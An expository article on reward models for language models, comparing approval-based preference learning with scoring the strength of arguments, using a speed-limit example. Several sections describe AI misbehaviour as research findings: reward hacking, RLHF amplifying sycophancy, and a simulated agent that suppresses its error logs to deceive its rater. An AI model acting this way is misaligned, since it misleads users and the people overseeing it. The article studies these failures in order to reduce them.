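# Reward models that score the strength of arguments rather than predicted approval

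## What a reward model learns and what makes an argument strong

A reward model is a program that reads a question and an answer and returns a numerical score. Developers use the scores to train a language model, adjusting it so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions (here, the answers the model could write). Most reward models use people's reactions as the standard for a good answer. Someone compares two answers and picks one, and the reward model learns to predict that choice.

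When people pick an answer, rate it, or give it a thumbs-up, they express approval, which can depend on many things besides the quality of the argument. A reward model could instead score the argument itself on whether the evidence for its premises is good, whether the premises bear on the conclusion, and whether the inference holds. Such a model could be called an "evidence-aware reward model", though this is not an established name. The relevant research is spread across preference learning, fact-checking, work on debate, and computational argumentation, the part of language processing that finds and grades arguments in text.

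In a hypothetical example, a city lowers its speed limit and accidents fall by 20%. A user tells a chatbot that the new limit caused the fall. In answer P, the chatbot agrees warmly and fluently, and says the 20% fall proves it. In answer Q, the chatbot points out that accidents fell by 18% over the same period in comparable cities with no new limit.

### From pairs of answers to a score

The method began with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watched two short clips of a program's behaviour and chose the better one, or marked a tie. The paper describes the reward fitted to these choices as a "preference-predictor", a hidden factor that explains the person's judgements, and this description still fits most reward models.

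*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, set the pattern for chatbots. The team hired about 40 contractors through a screening test. The contractors wrote sample answers for a first round of training, then ranked the model's own outputs on about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Every ranking can be split into pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair ranked above the other.

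To turn pairs into scores, developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden positive strength p, and that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r, and dividing top and bottom by the numerator, gives the usual form:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

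Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

Training adjusts the model's scores to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the score. This loss is close to zero when the chosen answer leads by a wide margin and large when the rejected answer scores higher, so training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The scorer is usually a language model with one small extra layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number.

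This formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a question changes no prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that this makes the zero level arbitrary for each prompt. The score is therefore hard to read as a grade for reasoning. One argument can score higher than another when both are terrible, and no point on the scale marks where an argument becomes good enough to accept.

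### Raising the score

The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO, in InstructGPT) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the policy is trained to maximise the average reward minus a constant times the KL divergence, a measure of how far its probabilities have moved from where they began. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is to stop the policy from losing abilities it had before. The penalty also helps because the reward model was trained on human choices for only certain kinds of answers and its scores elsewhere are extrapolation, while a policy that stays near its starting point mostly writes answers of the familiar kinds.

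Best-of-N selection requires no further training. The policy writes N answers to the same question, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared this procedure with reinforcement learning, using a second, "gold" reward model as a stand-in for the truth. Reinforcement learning moved the policy further from its starting point to achieve the same gain, but the relation between the score being optimised and the gold score was similar for both methods. With enough optimisation, the gold score peaked, and the gain the reward model predicted diverged from the gain measured by the gold model.

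That gap allows reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward by exploiting errors in the score without getting better at what the score was meant to measure. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes this as optimising for spurious correlations in the reward model. It gives an early example in which researchers rewarded text generators for sharing words with a reference text, and the generators produced broken sentences full of words from the reference.

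More data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) fitted reward models to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, some clean and some noisy. Across ten settings, the best gold-score gain that optimisation could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each equal gain required multiplying the data by a larger factor than the one before. More comparisons can also only bring the score closer to the preferences behind them, so if raters like warmth, a larger dataset will capture that preference more accurately.

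### What the score contains

According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, a reward model's score represents whichever aspects of the answers the annotators used to judge them, on the answers they happened to see. A rater who picks P over Q may have judged the causal claim, liked the tone, or skimmed, but the dataset records the same single bit in each case. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) attributes models' learned preference for longer or more polite answers to this compression.

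Approval still carries information about accuracy. OpenAI asked its contractors to weigh truthfulness, and the results reflect this. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite false answers. On tasks where the output had to use only information from a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But the InstructGPT paper lists mistakes that remained after training, including failing to notice when an instruction rests on a false premise. A model faces much the same problem when a user confidently offers a doubtful causal explanation.

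In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied which features of an answer are rewarded in seven preference datasets. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, then trained a small network (a sparse autoencoder) to express the difference between two answers as a handful of features. A language model described each feature, and a regression estimated how much it changed an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant. On LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between chatbots, headings, lists and bold type were associated with a win rate 19 points higher. In the Community Alignment dataset, optimistic framing that left out criticism was associated with a win rate 12 points higher. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, expressing uncertainty or deflecting was associated with a win rate 14 points lower.

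These are correlations, so raters may have been reacting to something else that tends to accompany the feature. That hardly matters for a reward model, since, as Movva and colleagues observe, a model can learn a feature whether or not it caused the choice. Two other findings give some reason for less pessimism. Raters' preferences differ by setting, and Reddit users preferred answers with a critical stance, which the Community Alignment raters marked down. The features also recovered only about two thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing, and they came from a text representation that the researchers think is unlikely to encode correctness, so the unexplained third could include some respect for good reasoning.

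A reward model also cannot learn a distinction that never appears in its training pairs. Movva and colleagues separate the preferences a dataset can measure, which depend on how the two answers differ, from those the raters express. If both answers in every pair make the same causal error, even careful ratings will not teach the reward model to penalise it. Averaging over many raters does not produce a neutral judge either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that pooled comparisons yield a single score whose meaning depends on who was sampled and how the fitting weighs their disagreements. The InstructGPT paper states that its models follow the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly its contractors and researchers.

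The labels determine what the score means, so none of this is a fault in the Bradley-Terry formula. Lambert notes that a developer can train on pairs of correct and incorrect answers with the same loss. A developer could also train on the choices of careful readers told to ignore tone and check the inference.

### Scorers that give reasons

Many developers now have a language model, called an LLM judge, compare or grade answers instead of having people choose between them. A widely copied prompt, which Lambert reproduces from the chatbot evaluation MT-Bench, tells the judge to compare answers impartially on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and not to favour long answers. Accuracy is the criterion closest to argument quality, but the list doesn't include whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

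*CDRRM* (2026) describes a wider shift from reward models that give only a score to ones that write a critique before the verdict, often with a rubric, a list of criteria for the question at hand. The critique makes the reasons visible, which is useful, and such a model may be closer to an evidence-aware scorer, but its training target needs checking. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes the rubric (the paper's example criteria include factual correctness and tone) and another applies it. Both are still trained to predict approval, with a reward of 1 when the verdict matches the recorded preference and 0 otherwise. If the raters preferred P, a rubric under which P wins earns the reward, even if sensible criteria would have favoured Q.

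Mathematics and programming also allow verifiable rewards, which are computed by checking a solution against a known answer, a test or a proof. Outcome reward models extend this idea by learning to predict whether a solution ends in the right answer, but Lambert warns that their training does not capture errors in the reasoning along the way. Process reward models learn from labels on each step instead, so they come closer to scoring an inference. Both kinds of model need someone who can say what is correct, and nobody has an answer key for the city's accidents.

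### The parts of a strong argument

A reward model that grades arguments could score the qualities listed in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017), the most widely used inventory. The paper surveys theories from Aristotle onwards and organizes them into a taxonomy of 15 qualities. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) still reprints the original definitions. The top-level logical quality is cogency. An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient for drawing it.

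A premise is acceptable if it is rationally worthy of belief. The taxonomy uses this standard instead of truth because the truth is often unclear. Evidence helps determine whether a premise is acceptable. For example, the premise that accidents fell by 20% is acceptable if police records show it.

A premise is relevant if, supposing it is true, it changes how likely the conclusion is. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) rewrote the definitions in plain language and put the words "assuming they are true" into those for relevance and sufficiency. That clause is worth keeping because it lets a scorer judge whether an 18% fall elsewhere would matter before checking whether anyone measured such a fall. P's warmth is irrelevant because it is not evidence about what caused anything.

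Premises are sufficient if together they give enough support to make it rational to draw the conclusion. P's one premise is acceptable and relevant but not sufficient, because accidents would also have fallen after the new limit if they were falling everywhere.

Argument strength is how much the premises support the conclusion if the evidence for them is good, but the term has also been used in other ways. Wachsmuth and colleagues left "strength" out of their taxonomy because its definition was unclear, and they cite earlier work that scored the "argument strength" of student essays by how many readers would be persuaded. That score measures persuasiveness, which is how far an argument moves a given audience's belief and can be high even when the argument is weak.

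Deductive validity is the strongest kind of support, in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The standard is demanding, but a scorer that checked only validity would be easy to game. P could argue that whenever accidents fall after a speed limit drops, the lower limit caused the fall; that the limit dropped and accidents fell; and that the lower limit therefore caused the fall. The inference is valid, but nobody should accept the first premise, so the scorer must also check the premises. Most everyday arguments aren't meant to be deductively valid, and new information can always overturn them.

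### What approval can reward by itself

The taxonomy's three tiers are logic, rhetoric and dialectic. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) explains that the fifteenth entry, overall quality, is the subjective weighting of the other fourteen.

| Tier | Main quality | Its parts |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Cogency | Acceptability, relevance and sufficiency of the premises |
| Rhetoric | Effectiveness | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate style, arrangement |
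| Dialectic | Reasonableness | Acceptability to the audience, contribution to resolving the issue, rebuttal of foreseeable counterarguments |

Rhetoric is the tier that approval can reward even when an argument fails in the others. Wachsmuth and colleagues call argumentation effective if it persuades the audience of the author's stance "or corroborates agreement with" it. P meets the second condition because it confirmed, in clear and friendly prose, a conclusion the user already believed. It therefore counts as effective even though the user has no better reason for the belief than before. Cogency depends on what it would be rational to believe, which a reader's approval does not establish.

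Approval can directly reward one part of the dialectical tier, acceptance by the audience. Rebutting foreseeable counterarguments, another part, is different because it depends on what the counterarguments are. The trend in other cities is a counterargument that is very easy to foresee, and it is missing from P.

The tiers overlap in practice, because good reasons are one means of persuasion. When three experts scored 304 short texts for the taxonomy, cogency and effectiveness correlated at 0.81. Approval may therefore track logic tolerably well in ordinary writing, but a policy under training can change the mix of answers, and optimisation can amplify any bias the raters have. Researchers also disagree about how to separate argument quality from persuasion. *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues, 2024) reviews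 83 papers. Some define quality as a preference between arguments, which is what a Bradley-Terry model fits, while others refuse to reduce quality to persuasion.

### Scoring the two answers about the speed limit

A reward model trained on approval should prefer P if people like this user made the choices it was trained on, because P agrees with them, reads well and doesn't require them to give anything up. If accident statisticians had made those choices, the same formula might favor Q. When answers like P win regularly, training makes the policy more sycophantic. It learns to endorse a user's belief because the user holds it, even when the belief is wrong.

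A reward for persuasion depends on what the designer measures. If the reward is the user's agreement with the answer at the end of the conversation, P is the safe choice. If it is the change in the user's belief, P receives almost no reward because the user already agreed, while Q receives some if the user reconsiders. An LLM judge with the MT-Bench criteria could prefer either one, depending on how it weighs accuracy against the other criteria.

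An evidence-aware reward model should prefer Q to P. P's evidence that the new limit caused the 20% fall is that the fall came after it, which is insufficient. Q includes a relevant comparison. If similar cities improved almost as much without the limit, the limit is much less likely to have caused the whole fall. To earn this preference, Q must not include the claim that the limit had no effect, because the comparison doesn't show that. The 18% figure also needs a source, and the other cities must actually be comparable. If they all rebuilt their most dangerous junctions that year, the comparison no longer shows what would have happened without a new limit, and Q's advantage over P is smaller.

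## Why approval and argument strength come apart: formal analysis

Suppose raters prefer answers like P to answers like Q 62% of the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) that even a mild preference like this can have a large effect on the chatbot. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a policy on a reward model fitted to people's choices.

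### How training magnifies a small preference

Shapira and colleagues write the constant that multiplies the KL penalty for drifting from the starting policy as 1/β, so a larger β means a weaker penalty and harder optimisation. If the policy could assign any probabilities at all, the best one for a question x would be

π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here π_base is the starting policy, y is an answer and r is its reward. Z is the average of exp(β r) over the starting policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any policy π, the quantity that training maximises equals (log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)) / β. Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy. In this idealised picture, training only changes how often the policy gives answers it could already give.

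Now let g be 1 for an answer that endorses the user's false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. The trained policy's average of g is the starting policy's average of g × exp(β r), divided by Z. Subtracting the starting average of g gives

change in agreement = Cov(g, exp(β r)) / Z

with the covariance taken over the starting policy's answers. Agreement grows exactly when agreeing answers tend to have larger weights exp(β r), and it shrinks when correcting answers do. The same formula holds for any other feature of an answer, such as its length or its use of headings.

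In the speed-limit example, treat the user's causal claim as false for now. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 62% preference corresponds to a score difference of log(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.5. Suppose that 30% of the starting policy's answers are like P and 70% are like Q, that all answers of one kind get the same score, and that β is 2. A P-type answer then has exp(2 × 0.5), or about 2.72, times the weight of a Q-type answer. After training, the share of P-type answers is

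(0.3 × 2.72) / (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.54

The policy now sides with the user more often than not. Harder optimisation raises the rate to 76% at β = 4 and over 98% at β = 10, although the raters' preference is still 62%.

The size of the shift also depends on the starting policy. Shapira and colleagues show that it is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the starting share of agreeing answers. They conclude that there is almost nothing to amplify when a policy is confident in its own knowledge. Heavy optimisation weakens this protection. If P-type answers start at 1%, their share stays below 3% at β = 2 but reaches 60% at β = 10.

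Best-of-N selection behaves differently because it uses only the ranking of the answers, so a score gap of 0.01 has the same effect as a gap of 0.5. If every P-type answer outscores every Q-type answer, the system returns a P whenever at least one of its N samples is a P. If P-type answers start with a 30% share, the chance of this is 1 − 0.7^N, which is 76% for four samples and 94% for eight.

### From raters' choices to the reward gap

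When raters compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one, the log-odds that they pick the agreeing answer measure how strongly they prefer it. Shapira and colleagues prove that the average of these log-odds over such pairs equals the mean reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers, if the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity. If the average is positive, the reward model therefore gives agreeing answers a higher mean reward, and weak optimisation will increase agreement.

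Log-odds give lopsided defeats a lot of influence, so a simple count of wins can mislead. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are like P and beat Q 62% of the time, while the tenth is so gushing that raters reject it 999 times in 1,000. Agreement still wins 56% of comparisons, but its average reward is about 0.25 lower than that of correction. Very weak optimisation would reduce agreement by removing the gushing answers. But at β = 2, the exponential weights favour high-scoring answers like P, and total agreement rises from 30% to about 51%. Comparing only average scores would have wrongly predicted a fall. Likewise, a few very high-scoring corrections can make optimisation favour correction even when agreement has the higher average score.

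Real choices rarely fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, so Shapira and colleagues derive a lower bound on the reward gap that allows for prediction error. Suppose all actual and predicted win probabilities between the two kinds of answer lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the model's predictions are off by ε on average. The reward gap is then at least the average log-odds minus ε / (δ(1 − δ)). With probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and average log-odds of 0.49, the gap is guaranteed to be positive if the average error is below about 4 percentage points.

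Raters may favour agreement because they find it kinder to the user or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Based on the second explanation, Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, as happens when chatbot users click thumbs-up.

### The penalty that cancels the rise

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents agreement from rising is

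λ = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative

where m₁ and m₀ are the average weights exp(β r) of agreeing and correcting answers. In the speed-limit example, m₁ / m₀ is exp(1), so λ is 0.5. That is exactly the reward gap, so P and Q now score the same and P-type answers stay at 30%. Of all the policies that agree with the false belief no more often than the starting policy, the penalty yields the one closest in KL divergence to what training would otherwise have produced. Whatever else the raters' preferences taught the policy is disturbed as little as possible.

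The penalty does nothing about the 30% that was there at the start. To apply it, a developer must know whether an answer agrees with the user and whether the user is wrong. Agreement is hard to detect because an answer can endorse a claim through selective framing, and a policy trained against a detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Determining whether the user is wrong is much of what an evidence-aware reward model is meant to do. Penalizing all agreement would avoid that question, but it would also penalize the chatbot for agreeing with users who are right. The penalty also treats all corrections alike, including one that rests on an invented accident figure.

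Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction. They point to earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and got less sycophantic answers from best-of-N selection.

### A test on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions with a user's opinion attached. In some, the user tentatively suggests a wrong answer, for example that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In others, the user challenges the chatbot's first reply and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

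Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This rate was similar for all three reward models, which had from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, and was slightly higher when the user challenged the chatbot. The team then ran best-of-N selection on answers from a different language model. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts.

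The second result is more convincing because that model wrote its answers without being told which side to take. The 30–40% figure depends on contrived answers. The agreeing ones were written under instructions not to hint that the user might be wrong, so they were probably more assured and encouraging than a chatbot's ordinary replies. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have been responding to style, and they did not control for length or warmth. Some of the questions are also odd tests of false belief, such as one in which the user asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and guesses blue.

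Corrections scored higher on most prompts, so optimising against these reward models would often make a policy *less* sycophantic. It is unclear how far this carries over to disputed causal claims. A reward model may simply detect a wrong answer to a trivia question, but there is nothing comparable to detect in a claim about the city's accidents. The experiment also sorted answers by their conclusions, so a correction counted as one even if its argument was terrible.

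### Argument strength as a likelihood ratio

Probability theory offers a way to measure the argument itself. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, treat an argument as a conclusion together with evidence for it, and treat probabilities as degrees of belief. Bayes' theorem then determines how far the evidence should move someone:

odds on the conclusion afterwards = odds before × P(evidence | conclusion true) / P(evidence | conclusion false)

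The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Hahn and Oaksford distinguish how convinced someone ends up from the "force" of the argument, which is how much it changes their conviction. They give the likelihood ratio as one measure of force.

Suppose the conclusion that the new speed limit prevents accidents starts with a probability of 0.5, and a fall of about 20% has a probability of 0.8 if the limit works and 0.2 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, which raises the probability that the limit works to 0.80. Q's comparison changes this. If accidents fell by 18% in similar cities without a new limit, a fall of this size was likely here even if the limit doesn't work, with a probability of, say, 0.7. The ratio drops to 0.8 / 0.7, or about 1.14, and the probability falls back to 0.53, so the same accident figures now provide very little support for the conclusion.

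A user who began 90% sure that the limit works would be 97% sure after hearing P's evidence and 91% sure after hearing Q's as well. A sceptic who began at 20% would go to 50% and then back to 22%. They end up far apart, but they can agree that the accident figures have a likelihood ratio of 4 without the comparison and 1.14 with it. Hahn and Oaksford argue more generally that people with different starting beliefs should still agree about the relative strength of arguments, unless they also disagree about the reasons themselves. A reward based on the likelihood ratio therefore depends less on the audience than one based on how convinced the audience ends up.

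The measure also correctly handles some arguments that a check of logical form gets wrong. "God exists, because God exists" is deductively valid but has no force, since it should change nobody's mind. Arguments from ignorance, such as "nobody has shown that the limit fails", vary in strength. If researchers ran a study that would probably have detected a failure and it found none, that is good evidence that the limit holds. If nobody looked, the lack of a finding was equally likely whether or not the limit holds, so the ratio is 1. The ratio is also 1 when a chatbot that agrees with everyone agrees with a claim.

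The same calculation determines whether a premise is relevant, but the answer can depend on what other evidence has been given. Taken alone, the accident trend in other cities is not evidence about whether this city's limit works. It becomes relevant once someone cites the local fall as evidence, because it changes how surprising that fall is. The probabilistic account allows relevance to change as information arrives, which Hahn and Oaksford consider an advantage. A scorer that checked each premise against the conclusion in isolation would discard the best premise in Q.

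In reply to the common objection that nobody knows these probabilities precisely, Hahn and Oaksford say that rough numbers or ranges are often enough, and that one can test how much precision a problem needs. If the 0.7 in the example is varied from 0.6 to 0.8, the final probability stays between 0.50 and 0.57, so P's argument is weak across the whole range. The choice of alternative explanations matters more. The 0.2 seemed reasonable until someone thought of a general decline in accidents, and no formula would have supplied that idea.

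Researchers also disagree about the strength of long arguments. The philosopher Douglas Walton defends an old rule that a chain of deductive steps is as strong as its weakest step. Calculating with probabilities can give a lower figure. If a conclusion needs five independent premises and each is 90% likely, the chance that all five are true is 59%. Hahn and Oaksford defend the probabilistic treatment, but they describe a complete Bayesian theory of argument strength as a goal not yet reached. *The rationality of informal argumentation* (2007) develops their account further, with experiments.

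### What the rater cannot see

Suppose one chatbot searches the web, finds the figures for the other cities, and writes P anyway, while another searches, finds nothing, and also writes P. A rater who reads only P sees an argument with a likelihood ratio of 4 in both cases and cannot score the two differently.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model of this problem. In its model, each rater sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses according to the value they expect under that belief. Standard training assumes the rater saw everything, so the reward it learns is the value of what the rater believes happened, averaged over the possibilities they consider.

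Whether training favours hiding evidence depends on how suspicious the rater is. Suppose a rater values P at 2 if the chatbot left nothing out, since the user gets a clear and supported answer, and at −2 if the chatbot concealed the comparison. The rater values Q at 1. If the rater thinks something is missing with probability h, P has an expected value of 2 − 4h. This exceeds the value of Q when h is below 0.25, so training then favours concealment.

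Lang and colleagues found a threshold of this kind in a small simulation. A software agent had to install two packages and could suppress its error messages. The simulated rater saw only the log. When the rater was not suspicious enough of a log with no errors, the trained agent hid its failures. The switch from hiding to honest installation came exactly where the theory predicted.

More suspicion can cause a different problem. In a second simulation, a successful installation normally left no message, and a rater who doubted that silence meant success pushed the agent towards long logs that the rater did not want to read. Lang and colleagues call this "overjustification", lowering the true value of the work to make a better impression. They call hiding failures "deceptive inflation". Their main theorem covers cases in which what happened fully determines what the rater sees. If the policy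 that looks best to the rater is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the one that looks best must show at least one of these faults.

A developer who knew exactly what raters believed could correct for some of this. In four tests with simulated raters, standard training never found the best behaviour, while a version that modelled the rater's beliefs found it three times. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck, because the rater's choices did not contain enough information to identify the right reward. If two outcomes always look the same to raters, their choices reveal at most an average of the two outcomes' values. The gap closes for an ideal rater who knows how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly about the consequences, but Lang and colleagues consider that case unrealistic.

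Asking raters a better question may not be enough either. A developer could have them mark which answer the evidence supports, then train a reward model on the marks. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use the example of an AI system that guards a diamond to explain how this could go wrong. The system predicts what a security camera will show, and a component called the reporter answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Humans supply the reporter's training answers for cases they can understand.

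One possible reporter translates what the system has inferred about the room into human terms. Another predicts what a human would conclude from the video. Both give the same answers whenever the humans are right, but if a thief tampers with the camera so that the video looks normal, the first reports the theft and the second reports that the diamond is safe. Any mistake in the human labels gives the second reporter an advantage in training, because it reproduces the mistake.

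A reward model trained on judgements of argument strength could likewise learn to predict when raters will *think* an argument is strong. Christiano and colleagues are looking for methods that work even in the worst case, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. They show that this failure could happen but leave open how likely it is. A reward model can therefore score very well on held-out human labels and still only be predicting raters' opinions, unless some of those labels come from people who knew more than the raters it learned from.

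### The case for trusting approval

Approval is still informative. Mercier and Sperber propose in *Why do humans reason?* that the function of human reasoning is to devise and evaluate arguments. Mercier contrasts this with the classical view that people reason mainly to correct their own intuitions. If the proposal is right, human reasoning is suited to judging other people's arguments. A hired rater does roughly this when reading someone else's claim about a speed limit, whereas the user who made the claim is judging their own. This fits the conjecture that users are more biased than hired raters when rating answers to their own questions.

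Pooling the judgments of many raters can also help. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, applies to voters choosing between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is right with the same probability above one half, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If raters are somewhat better than chance at spotting the stronger argument, a large dataset of their choices could be a good guide to strength even though each choice is noisy.

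The theorem also implies that if independent raters are each more likely to be wrong than right, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each rater has a 38% chance of choosing Q, as in the speed-limit example, a majority of 101 independent raters will choose Q less than 1% of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, also find a tension between the two assumptions. Raters' errors are rarely independent if they all respond to the same fluent wording. Considering only questions with that wording can restore independence, but the raters may no longer be better than chance on those questions.

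*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, by Dietrich and List, raises a related problem. Jurors in a courtroom all rely on one body of evidence, so adding jurors doesn't help if that evidence is misleading. This is a serious limit when the goal is truth, but less so for argument strength, because a strength score should measure what the shared evidence supports. A large group of competent raters could assess P and Q very well if they all saw the comparison with other cities. If they saw only P, they would all lack the same piece of evidence.

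### When the two scores agree

The reweighting formula shows exactly when approval and argument strength would train the same policy. Adding a constant to all the scores for a question has no effect, and multiplying every score by a positive number is the same as changing β. So the two rewards train the same policy, after adjusting β, if each approval score equals a constant for that question plus a positive multiple of the strength score, with the same multiple for all questions. For best-of-N selection, it is enough that they rank the answers to each question in the same order.

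Raters' choices would produce a score for argument strength only if the raters saw the evidence that bears on the claim, or allowed correctly for what might be missing. They would have to judge how much an argument *should* change someone's mind, regardless of whether they already liked the conclusion. Warmth and agreement could not affect their choice between two equally strong arguments. These conditions would also have to hold for the unusual, high-scoring answers that optimisation favours, which may be scarce in the data.

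A much weaker condition is enough for approval to push the policy in the right direction. Suppose the strength of Q's argument adds 1 to its score with raters and P's agreement with the user adds 1.5, so P leads by 0.5, as in the example. If better instructions or more time led raters to give strength twice as much weight, Q would lead by 0.5 instead. The same training at β = 2 would then cut P-type answers from 30% to about 14%, even though raters liked agreement as much as before.

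## What people measure when they rate arguments

If better instructions can make raters care more about strength and less about agreement, the question they are asked matters a lot. Researchers have asked raters quite different questions, and some of the resulting labels are closer to argument strength than others.

### Experts and lay readers on the same texts

Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues built the Dagstuhl-15512 corpus to go with their taxonomy of argument quality. Three experts read 320 short arguments from online debates, ten for and ten against each of 16 topics, and scored each argument on all 15 qualities in the taxonomy. These scores separate the quality of the premises from style and emotional appeal, whereas a single preference combines them.

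*Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* reports that the team chose its three experts from seven candidates because they agreed well in a pilot. This makes the labels more consistent, but a fourth expert picked at random would probably agree with the three less than they agree with each other. Even so, *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* lists the corpus among many whose raters agree only moderately. How much raters agree also depends on which quality they rate. Researchers consider an argument's contribution to settling an issue less subjective than its effectiveness.

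Lay crowdworkers had already read the same arguments in pairs, picked the more convincing one and explained their choice. In *Argumentation Quality Assessment: Theory vs. Practice* (2017), Wachsmuth and colleagues compared these judgements with the experts' scores. Most of the crowdworkers' reasons matched a quality in the taxonomy, and the arguments they found more convincing tended to have higher expert scores.

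This result is encouraging for anyone trying to infer argument strength from ordinary readers' reactions, but the test is weak. The experts' own scores for cogency and effectiveness were closely correlated, so a reader who responded only to effectiveness would still seem to track cogency. The correlation may also be partly a halo effect, in which an expert who likes an argument rates it higher on every quality. Separating cogency from effectiveness would take many arguments that are sound but unpersuasive, or persuasive but unsound.

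### Would you use it in a speech?

IBM collected a much larger set of labels for Project Debater, its automated debating system. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019), by Shai Gretz and colleagues, describes the resulting 30,497 arguments, each with a quality score. Crowdworkers wrote one argument for and one against a controversial topic, and ten raters judged each argument. The raters had to set aside their own opinion and say yes or no to using the argument in a speech. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2023), which reuses the data, quotes the standard for high quality, which is whether a person preparing a speech "will be likely to use the argument as is".

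Ten yes-or-no answers then have to be combined into one score. *Reproducing the Argument Quality Prediction of Project Debater* (Zelch, Hagen and colleagues, 2025) describes the two methods that IBM used. One is a weighted average in which reliable raters count for more. If seven raters say yes, three say no and all have equal weight, the score is 0.7. If the three who said no have half the weight of the others, the score rises to 7 / 8.5, or about 0.82. The other method, MACE-P, fits a statistical model of each rater's trustworthiness and estimates the probability that "yes" is the right label, which pushes most scores towards 0 or 1. Argument quality has no answer key, so both methods measure reliability by agreement with other raters. A careful rater who often notices flaws that the others miss will therefore count for less under either method.

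Telling raters to disregard their own opinion should remove one obvious bias, but the question is still about how useful an argument is to an advocate. A speechwriter who supports the new speed limit would use P's claim that the 20% fall proves it works, but not Q's comparison with other cities. For an earlier IBM dataset, *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) made this even more explicit by asking raters to imagine the argument in a persuasive speech. It expected them to rate efficiently phrased arguments higher and arguments with typos lower.

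Gretz and colleagues found that effectiveness and global relevance (the taxonomy's name for helping to resolve the issue) best indicated a high overall score in their data. Neither quality belongs to the logical tier. The arguments are only a sentence or two long, so they often contain little inference to grade. *Let's discuss! Quality Dimensions and Annotated Datasets for Computational Argument Quality Assessment* (Ivanova, Huber and Niklaus, 2024) also classes the speech question as a measure of global relevance.

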